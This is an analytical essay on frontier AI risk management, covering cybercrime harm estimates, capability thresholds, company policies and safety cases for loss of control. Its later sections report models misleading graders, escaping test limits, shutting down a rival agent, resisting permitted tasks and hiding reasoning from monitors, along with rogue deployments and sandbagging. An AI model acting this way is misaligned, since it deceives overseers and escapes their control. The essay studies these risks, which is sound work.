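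It is also easier to show that a number is wrong than to show that a word like "significant" is. If a risk model implies a tenfold rise in damage and the records show no rise, someone has to find the mistake. In practice, the records are too poor to settle the matter quickly. Jackson and colleagues report that damage estimates vary widely between sources, and criminals, defenders and AI models all change at the same time. SaferAI hopes to register predictions before uplift trials, which would be a clearer test but would cover only the probability of success, not the number of criminals or the damage.

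Other industries offer some support for starting with rough numbers. The nuclear industry developed its risk models over decades, and one American assessment of five power plants drew on several hundred experts. But engineers can list a reactor's components and how they fail, while Jackson and colleagues point out that no such list exists for a general-purpose AI, and the system being assessed changes every few months.

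The defence is convincing for research. SaferAI's study exposed an ambiguous question, a lack of tests for deception and a flaw in how simulated experts handle uncertainty, all of which a verbal assessment would probably have missed. The defence is much less convincing as a reason to base a release decision on the total, especially when estimates from human and simulated experts can differ tenfold. Until that gap narrows, a developer that compares such a total with a limit on expected harm should show each group's result as well as the combined figure.

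### Coarser estimates and wider searches

One way to avoid false precision is to use broad bands. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, take this approach. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of a harm in bands that span orders of magnitude, and a matrix turns the two into one of ten risk levels. For the likelihood, the method multiplies three probabilities:

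*P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)*

With invented values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.04, the result is 0.0036, which falls in a band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Halving or doubling the last value keeps the result in the same band, so assessors who disagree by that much don't have to agree on a value.

The same feature can hide a real change. In the extortion example, AI raises the yearly harm from $10 million to $27.5 million. Both figures would fall in a band from $10 million to $100 million, so a developer would see no difference even though the harm had nearly tripled. Bands are useful for a first look at many hazards, when assessors need to separate nuisances from catastrophes, but they are less useful for estimating how much harm one more model adds, because the increase may be smaller than the width of a band.

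Wisakanto and colleagues also search for hazards more widely than SaferAI does. Their assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and trace how each could lead to harm. They also work backwards from possible harms to the features that would enable them. This approach is less likely to miss an unfamiliar danger than choosing scenarios partly from past crimes, but Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

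Jackson and colleagues describe another method, which represents attackers, defences and AI abilities as a network of connected variables. Assessors can then add a stronger defence and see how the chance of serious harm changes. But if an outcome depends on ten true-or-false conditions, experts may have to estimate a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Without extensions, the network also can't represent attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other.

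None of these methods can put a probability on a scenario that nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick's category for scenarios the analysts missed is of little help with a new AI model. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes making that category smaller by inventing disasters systematically. One team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe that has never happened, including what led to it and what might have stopped it. Insurance underwriters then estimate its probability and cost. An organising body publishes the account with a revised estimate of the overall risk, and the writers start on another account.

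Carpenter and colleagues describe losses with a standard formula from insurance:

*X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)*

*N(t)* is the number of catastrophes up to time *t*, and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. A kind of catastrophe that happens once in 50 years on average and costs $5 billion (invented figures) adds $100 million to the expected loss per year. An estimate based only on past events would put its contribution at zero until the first one happened. Having to spell out every step can also lower people's estimates, since a vague fear may then seem less likely.

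The proposal has a precedent in the American government's terrorism insurance programme, which has had insurers estimate their losses from a fictional radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario specified a precise place and time, so insurers could work out which customers would be affected. But they did not have to estimate the probability of the attack, which is much harder than estimating the losses. Underwriters would have to estimate that probability for AI disasters, without any record of similar events.

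A detailed story may also distort the underwriters' judgement. People often find a vivid account more believable than a vague one, although each added detail makes the exact sequence less likely. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, which should at least keep writers from rating the likelihood of their own plots. The organisers could also give some underwriters only a short summary. If those who read the full story considered the disaster far more likely, this would show that the storytelling had influenced the estimate.

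## Setting thresholds and deciding on release

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate of the added harm, such as $17.5 million a year, and a limit on how much harm is acceptable. A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm or on the probability of harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack unaided, at which a developer has promised to add safeguards or stop.

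### Why aviation limits risk and AI developers limit capability

Under aviation regulators' risk threshold, a system failure that would be catastrophic for an aircraft should occur less than once per billion flight hours. Nobody can test this directly, because supporting the claim at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from component failure records. If an aircraft has three independent control computers and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 0.001³, or one in a billion. But if 1% of failures had a cause that disabled all three, such as a shared software fault, the rate would be about once per 100,000 hours, 10,000 times the limit.

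AI developers stack several safeguards, but they can't treat them as independent, because an attacker looks for a request that gets past all of them. They also lack decades of failure records, and human and simulated experts' estimates of the harm from cybercrime sometimes differed tenfold. Testing whether a model can complete a task is much easier than estimating harm, and developers can do it before release. But ability alone is a poor guide to harm, since the same model could do far more damage as a public download than if only a hundred vetted customers could use it.

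Anterola and colleagues use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in 2024. In the extortion example, if only the chance of success changes, each extra percentage point adds $2 million a year in harm. An AI that can solve task 2 raises the chance from 5% to 6% and adds $2 million, while one that can solve task 3 raises it to 8% and adds $6 million. If the limit on added harm is $5 million a year, the capability threshold belongs at task 3, and the developer only has to test whether the AI can solve that task. A cautious developer would start preparing at task 2, in case the experts have underestimated how much AI helps.

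*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in established risk management, an organisation decides which risks it will accept before it analyses them. If a company sets the limit after seeing the results, it can choose a limit that its model already meets.

### What the companies have promised

Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 contain capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a release, according to Anterola and colleagues. The policies of the three best-known developers differ on cybercrime. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for it, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has none.

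| Policy | Cyber threshold, in short | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | High: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Safeguards before release |
| | Critical: without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Safeguards during development as well |
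| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" (wording of version 3.0) | A case that the remaining risk is acceptable before outside release |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | None | None specific to cybercrime |

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold refers to added harm, so its staff have to test the model and also estimate the model's effect on attackers. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

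Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so that a model is unlikely to cross a critical level between rounds of testing. Version 3.1 added lower levels that trigger a proportionate response to significant but less severe risks. So far these cover weapons, AI research and misalignment, but not cyberattacks. When a model reaches a critical level, staff assess the risk that remains after safeguards and support their conclusion with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For misuse, they do this before outside release but not before internal use.

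Google DeepMind's staff may also take other companies' models into account. If a similarly capable model with few safeguards is already public, one more release probably adds little risk. But if every company argues this way, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The same problem can arise in uplift trials that use older models for comparison.

Anthropic partly addresses this problem. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk is acceptable, but if a comparison with other companies' models plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must also approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model's risk is significant in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from models other companies have released.

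Anthropic has weakened its commitment to pause development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy required a pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to delay highly capable models only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It argues that if a careful developer stops alone, careless ones may end up leading the field. This is a real problem, but the change also means that Anthropic's commitment to delay can lapse when a competitor catches up.

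In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5's cyber capability as High and introduced extra safeguards and an access programme. Claude Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack more often than GPT-5.5, but Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's policy did not require any response, because it had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still restrict the model voluntarily.

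### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI first applied its Critical threshold in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the threshold. Without waiting for confirmation, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

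OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

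This is strong evidence of skill, but it doesn't by itself show that the threshold was met, because the threshold refers to "many" well-defended critical systems and the published examples cover only a few. OpenAI's staff had to judge whether these results would carry over to other systems, and they chose the more cautious reading.

Once Astra reached the threshold, OpenAI could release it only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. In tests with requests designed to get past the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Filters and account monitoring provide further protection, but *Path to Astra* does not report how often attacks get past all the safeguards combined. It also does not state what level of remaining harm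 would have led OpenAI to withhold the model.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports a weakness in monitoring: the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in the written reasoning that the monitors read. OpenAI found this mostly when it instructed Astra to evade the monitors, so the result is better evidence of what Astra can hide than of how often it does so.

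OpenAI released Astra broadly but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later. OpenAI's caution slowed its own work, since it paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

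Outsiders can see why OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, but they have much more difficulty judging whether its release was justified. OpenAI could make its next decision easier to check by announcing, before the tests, the highest failure rate it will accept for its combined safeguards.

### What Anthropic found about Claude Opus 5.5

AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress on every other dangerous capability. Anthropic will consider its threshold for such systems crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress has at least doubled in speed, the automation of research is plausibly the main cause, and further acceleration seems likely.

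When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, it did not find that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of research. According to an index of research automation that Anthropic published the same month, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

These two results are compatible. Suppose Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before. Research would then take 74% of the time, so it would be about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to halve the working time. In reality, Claude also helps with work that people lead, while staff lose time checking its output and waiting for computing power. The index measures who leads the work rather than how long it takes, so it isn't evidence for or against the finding about speed.

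Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work for the index. It could check their ratings by having people rate a random sample without seeing what the models gave. Independent checks would be especially valuable because Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and that decision affects whether it must seek outside review. Its policy requires a full external review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can also request a review.

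Some of the evidence on speed is public. Anterola and colleagues used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare Claude Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier:

*(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year*

The rate between two earlier Claude models was 16.4 points a year, so progress had become about 2.7 times as fast. That doesn't show that Mythos Preview crossed Anthropic's threshold, because the period was much shorter than a year and other causes, such as more computing power, could explain the increase.

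Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold of five times the normal rate of progress for at least three months, which matches OpenAI's wording. This adds one extra year of normal progress, (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1, the same as Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal rate for a year, (2 − 1) × 1 = 1. By this measure, the period up to Mythos Preview added about 0.6 of a year. Such tests are retrospective, since a model can contribute to research only once staff can use it.

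Anthropic has also made the threshold harder to cross. In April 2026, its policy compared progress with the rate the company would have expected without significant help from AI. By July, progress also had to reach twice the fastest sustained rate seen without such help, measured over at least three model generations. Further acceleration had to seem likely, whereas in April it only had to be possible.

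Anthropic also reworded its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In April, it admitted that many models already gave the "significant help" described in the threshold, if that phrase was read literally. The July version instead describes a model that can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. This revision may be an improvement, because a threshold that many harmless models cross is of little use. But a threshold does little to constrain a developer that can revise it when its models get close. Anthropic could report each result under both wordings for a year after a change.

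### A common limit for cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a minimum threshold for cybercrime that all developers could share. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much harm public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add.

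For phishing and account theft, for example, they assume 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each. That comes to $80 billion. AI adds 20% more attempts, and 12% of these succeed:

*80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion*

Doing the same for the other nine kinds of attack gives:

| Attacks | Baseline per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, common malware, email fraud and ransomware against small firms | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
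| Ransomware and data theft against large firms | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks on well-defended organisations, suppliers and infrastructure | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to reduce criminals' effective access to 1 / 67.9, or about 1.5%, of what public release would give them. The paper estimates how close each release condition comes to this:

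| Release condition | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues set the parameters themselves and describe the results as illustrative. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they have no source for the effect of each release condition. If criminals got just over three times as much access through vetted customers as assumed, that option would also exceed $1 billion. The 1.5% target also depends on the baseline, and would be about 7% if the baseline were $100 billion and 0.7% if it were $1 trillion.

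The $1 billion limit comes from laws in California and New York, but California's figure applies to damage from a single incident, not a yearly total. About three quarters of the estimated added harm comes from attacks that each cause losses of between $10,000 and $550,000. A model could add tens of billions of dollars a year in such losses without contributing to any incident large enough to meet the legal definition. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the figure only as a reference point.

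They also set the benefit to defenders at zero. If better defences cancelled all the added harm in the first row of the table of attacks, $18.25 billion would remain. Another weak point is the 60% success rate for attacks on large firms, which is based on Mythos Preview completing 6 of 10 runs of the simulated attack. Multiplying estimates for the separate steps gives a rate of 8.4%, which would still put the total at about $52 billion.

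None of these changes brings public access close to $1 billion, and Anterola and colleagues rely most on this result. However, it depends heavily on their assumptions about how many attacks AI adds. The assumed increases would have to be about 68 times smaller to get below the limit, so that AI raised phishing attempts by roughly 0.3% instead of 20%. Data on actual attacks should be able to show which figure is closer. The calculation also compares the model with a world without AI, not with the models criminals already have.

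### A trigger that one success can set off

Under the paper's proposal, a developer would add cyber safeguards once a model had completed the 32-step simulated attack at a rate "distinguishable from zero", meaning that the lower end of the exact confidence interval was above zero. Evaluators would fix the token limit, the harness and the number of runs in advance. The trigger doesn't use the dollar figures.

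Anterola and colleagues intend this to prevent a single chance result from deciding the matter, but it doesn't. After one success in *n* runs, the lower end of the 95% interval is:

*1 − 0.975^(1/n)*

That is 0.25% for 10 runs, 0.025% for 100 and 0.0025% for 1,000. It is never zero, so the rule just means "at least one success".

The simpler rule is defensible because a model that can't complete the attack will fail however many runs it gets. But a scoring error or an unnoticed shortcut could produce a false success. The result also depends on the number of runs. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 5% chance of triggering the rule with at least one success in 10 runs, and a 39% chance in 100. A developer who wants to avoid the trigger therefore has a reason to register as few runs as possible.

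A better rule would require the lower end to exceed a stated positive rate. For a rate of 5%, a model would need at least 3 successes in 10 runs or 7 in 50. The table shows how often each rule would trigger:

| True success rate | At least 1 in 10 | At least 3 in 10 | At least 7 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% | 90% |
| 60% | over 99% | 99% | over 99% |

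With 10 runs, the stricter rule, which has a 5% limit, would miss a model with a 20% success rate about two thirds of the time. Fifty runs would largely solve this problem. At $85 a run, they would cost $4,250, which any large developer can afford. The choice of rule would have mattered for GPT-5.5, whose reported results range from 1 to 3 completions in 10. Any of these results would trigger the original rule, but only 3 in 10 would trigger the stricter one.

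The 5% limit still needs to be justified. Anterola and colleagues preferred a limit of zero, partly because it is harder to dispute. A lower limit would be safer if attackers can easily retry, since a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. With a limit of 1%, evaluators would need to see 2 successes in 10 runs, or 3 in 50, to conclude that a model exceeds it.

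The trigger also fits poorly with the paper's estimate of harm. Under public access, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add an estimated $49.9 billion a year in harm, about fifty times the $1 billion limit. Anyone who accepted these figures would need a much earlier trigger. The argument for this trigger is that no model before 2026 had completed the attack, so the first completion is a clear sign of new ability, though not of a particular amount of harm.

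Anterola and colleagues propose no working threshold for biological weapons because they found no test that covers the whole path to harm, that other groups have validated, and on which the best models still score well below the maximum.

### What the law requires, and who decides

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Those who sign it agree to identify and analyse these risks, set criteria in advance for acceptable risk, and release a model only if it meets those criteria. They also report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices fit these rules and California's, contains risk tiers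 for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must follow it and publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new model. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a model could contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

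California's law defines catastrophic harm but doesn't set an acceptable probability for it. Anterola and colleagues point out that a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, but not for missing a common standard. A company that makes few or vague promises therefore runs less legal risk than one that makes strict ones. The EU's AI Office can investigate and fine developers, so it has more scope to challenge a weak assessment, but under the Code the developer still proposes the criteria.

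The practical argument for leaving this decision to developers is that they know their models best, and that a government setting a limit on expected harm today would have to enforce it with estimates that can be wrong by a factor of ten. But developers earn money from a release, while other people bear most of the harm from cybercrime. Anthropic itself thinks third parties would ideally decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate, and Google DeepMind notes that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them.

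Under a division of labour like aviation's, elected governments would decide how much harm is acceptable. A technical agency would translate that limit into capability thresholds and safeguard requirements, and developers would test their models against them. The agency would need data that hardly anyone publishes, such as how often people with false identities pass customer checks, how often criminals take over legitimate accounts, and how often users get past filters. Governments could require developers to report these figures now, before anyone agrees on a limit.

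## Assessing the risk that a model acts against its developers

The risk that a model acts against its developers is harder to estimate than the risk of cybercrime because assessors have no baseline and few past events to count. The model may also change its behaviour in response to the test.

The usual name for this danger is loss of control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines it for AI agents that a developer's own staff use. Control is lost when people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agents' changes to the company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues considered using SaferAI's method for misuse to assess this risk, but found that every stage of it fails. MITRE's catalogue splits cyberattacks into steps, but no established framework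 does the same for the path to loss of control. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, and tests of propensity are too immature to supply reliable inputs.

The absence of catastrophes is weak evidence of safety. Suppose five companies had each used AI agents for two years without a catastrophe. Like ten trials without a failure, those ten company-years would still be compatible with a catastrophe rate of up to 26% per company per year. The early years also involved much weaker models.

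Tests may also miss what happens in practice, even when the model doesn't recognise them as tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed. They paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

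### How a safety case works

Without a usable estimate, developers rely on a structured argument called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) brought the method to AI, arguing that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic sketched some safety cases in 2024 and wanted the arguments to be clear, checkable and, ideally, able to put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

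A safety case starts with a top claim, divides it into sub-claims, and gives the evidence and remaining doubts for each. In a hypothetical case for a coding agent that a developer's engineers will use for six months, the top claim is that the agent is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no harmful aims it would pursue in this work | 2,000 test tasks with a chance to misbehave | It may have recognised the tests |
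| It lacks the skill to do serious harm unnoticed | Trials in which testers told it to try | Better elicitation might bring out more skill |
| Monitors would flag a serious attempt | Staff staged attempts and counted the alerts | Real attempts may look different |
| Staff could stop it in time | Four drills | All four took place in working hours |
| The list of ways to do harm is complete enough | Review by two outside teams | Nobody can list what they haven't imagined |

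Suppose the argument depends on five independent sub-claims, and the author is 95% confident in each. Confidence in the whole argument is then 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The other 23% is the chance that at least one sub-claim is false, not the chance of a catastrophe. For example, the monitors could fail without any harm following if the agent never attempts anything.

The 77% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the five sub-claims are independent. Confidence in the whole would be 95% if they could only be wrong together, and 75% if no two could be wrong at once.

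A shared cause of error can also mean that the 95% was too high. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the company's records understate how much access the agent has, in which case each sub-claim is only 60% likely to hold. Confidence in the whole argument then falls to 0.8 × 0.95⁵ + 0.2 × 0.6⁵, or about 63%. The result also depends on the number of sub-claims, since splitting the same argument into ten parts and giving each 95% would produce 60%. The calculation is still useful for finding the weakest sub-claim, but its result shouldn't be reported as the probability that the system is safe.

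Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the method engineers use for safety cases carries over to advanced AI. Engineers first draw a boundary around the system and state the conditions in which it will operate. They usually consider harm from intended use rather than from an adversary. An AI agent can change its surroundings, and one that works against its developers is an adversary inside the boundary.

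### METR's inspection of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, attempts to assess this risk from outside. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how each company used them. They studied the models' capabilities and alignment, and the companies' monitoring.

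80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses the findings in terms of motive, opportunity and means, as in a criminal investigation. In one exercise, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining he was a hostile Claude and looking for a way to set up a group of agents without anyone noticing. The tester may know things about computer security that a model doesn't, but a model can try far more ideas than one person can in three weeks.

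METR concluded that AI companies' own agents could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which some of them would keep working by themselves without anyone at the company noticing, and that they plausibly had reasons to do so. This conclusion doesn't establish how likely such a deployment was, how long it would last or how much harm it would do. But it undermines the first two sub-claims in the invented case, at least for small-scale misbehaviour. A developer who accepts METR's finding has to rely much more on monitoring and on being able to stop the agents.

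### Anthropic's argument, claim by claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains an argument of this kind about Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that it calls Model 2. The company divides misalignment into the kinds it knows about and the kinds it might have missed. It divides the second group again, into misalignment that is pervasive and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The argument has eight claims:

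| Claim | In short |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context is low |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment |
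| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment |
| 7 | The list of threats is sufficient |
| 8 | The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low |

Claims 3 and 6 deal with the worst case, a model that is badly misaligned throughout, without anyone knowing. Anthropic considers its safeguards only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from such a model, so the argument depends mainly on claim 3, that the model is not misaligned in this way.

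Anthropic gives four reasons for claim 3. Experience with its earlier models and its assessment of the current models' alignment each make such misalignment unlikely. Its experiments with deliberately adversarial training and the training that these particular models received each make it somewhat unlikely. No single reason is enough to show that it is "very unlikely", so that conclusion depends on combining them.

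Four reasons to think a model is sound can together make a strong case if they are independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor starts with a 20% chance of hidden, pervasive misalignment, and that each reason is three times as likely to hold if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. The odds against misalignment rise from 4 to 1 to 4 × 3⁴ = 324 to 1, which leaves a chance of 0.3%. But the assessments of earlier and current models may have missed the same thing. If all four reasons shared one such flaw and counted as a single reason, the odds would be only 12 to 1, and the chance about 8%. If safeguards fail 40% of the time, the chance of an unprevented catastrophe would be at most about 0.1% in the first case and 3% in the second.

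Claim 5 has four parts, because safeguards work better against some threats than others. Anthropic separates reversible from irreversible harm in internal use, and separately considers diffuse sandbagging, in which a model underperforms slightly across many tasks. It considers catastrophe less likely from customers' use than from internal use, though its safeguards are only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from customers' use. A test of the public service would therefore miss what Anthropic regards as the larger part of the risk.

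The report lists four ways in which the argument could be wrong. The models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. Evaluation awareness may be more common than the company thinks, and context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful. Evaluation awareness would probably weaken several of the claims at once, so it is unsafe to multiply the confidence in each claim as if they were independent. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. A model can spot inconsistencies, but its approval is weak evidence on the main question because a misaligned model would have a reason to approve.

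### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated a "very low" rating for the more capable Claude Fable 5 and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as adding that the risk was higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

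Three weeks later the risk rating was "low", one step higher than before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, states that the risk "remains" low and refers to the August report, so Opus 5.5 did not cause the increase.

ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese news article, reports that Anthropic raised its risk assessment by one level, mainly because of Mythos 5's behaviour in tests. The model sometimes misled graders or users about the quality of its work and tried to get around the limits of its test environment. When several agents competed in a shared workspace, it shut down a rival. It also resisted some permitted tasks that it judged unethical. Results from cybersecurity tests contributed too, though Anthropic withheld some details.

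These situations were controlled and deliberately extreme, so they are weak evidence of how often the model would behave like this at work, but they are evidence against a claim that it has no such tendencies. The change from "very low" to "low" is harder to interpret because the February and August reports covered different models and defined their subjects differently. Readers can tell that Anthropic became more worried, but not whether it thinks the risk doubled or rose tenfold.

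### OpenAI's plan for training runs

Most safety cases concern a finished model, but an agent can misbehave while it is still learning. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with their most advanced models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

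The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical part of the plan. Developers would check training data for tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit flaws in a task. They would track how often a model recognises tests and set levels at which a run must stop. They would contain the agents, keep records that nobody can alter, and monitor runs live with a system that can alert a person and pause the run automatically.

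OpenAI wants this live monitoring to miss as little as possible, which can produce many false alarms. Suppose agents complete a million sessions a day, ten of which go seriously wrong. A monitor that catches 99% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise about 1,010 alerts, only about ten of them real. The developer can't pause training for each alert, so it needs a quick second check to identify the real ones.

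The other part of the proposal concerns people. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi lists the proposal's main elements, including written dissents, approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and a statement of the remaining risk. He thinks the plan would be a large improvement but wouldn't be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known problems, and would count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting attempts seems right, because a developer that counts only successful ones learns nothing about the model's aims while containment holds.

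OpenAI limited the proposal to reinforcement learning, but by November it had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it moves from there to the public. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it can't yet be sure of the model's alignment. The company had resumed its most advanced training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

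### What written reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. A written plan to cheat is strong evidence of such intentions, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence against them, because the reasoning may leave out some of what shaped the action.

That absence is even weaker evidence with GPT-6 Astra, which writes down less incriminating information than its predecessor, mainly when told to evade monitoring. Suppose an assessor gives a model a 10% chance of having a hidden harmful tendency, and reading its reasoning would reveal the tendency 90% of the time. If the assessor reads the reasoning and finds no sign of the tendency, the chance falls to about 1%. If the reasoning would reveal it only half the time, the chance falls only to about 5%. A safety case written for the older model would therefore overstate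 the evidence that the newer one is safe, even if every test result were identical.

OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Its research index, *Safety Systems*, lists studies of how to measure monitorability and what affects it. One measure, g-mean², is the share of bad runs that a monitor flags multiplied by the share of good runs that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of bad runs and 10% of good ones scores 0.81, and so does one that flags 99% of bad runs and 18% of good ones. The second monitor is better at preventing a catastrophe but bothers staff with more false alarms. OpenAI now recommends adding other measures, including one of the risk that remains after controls.

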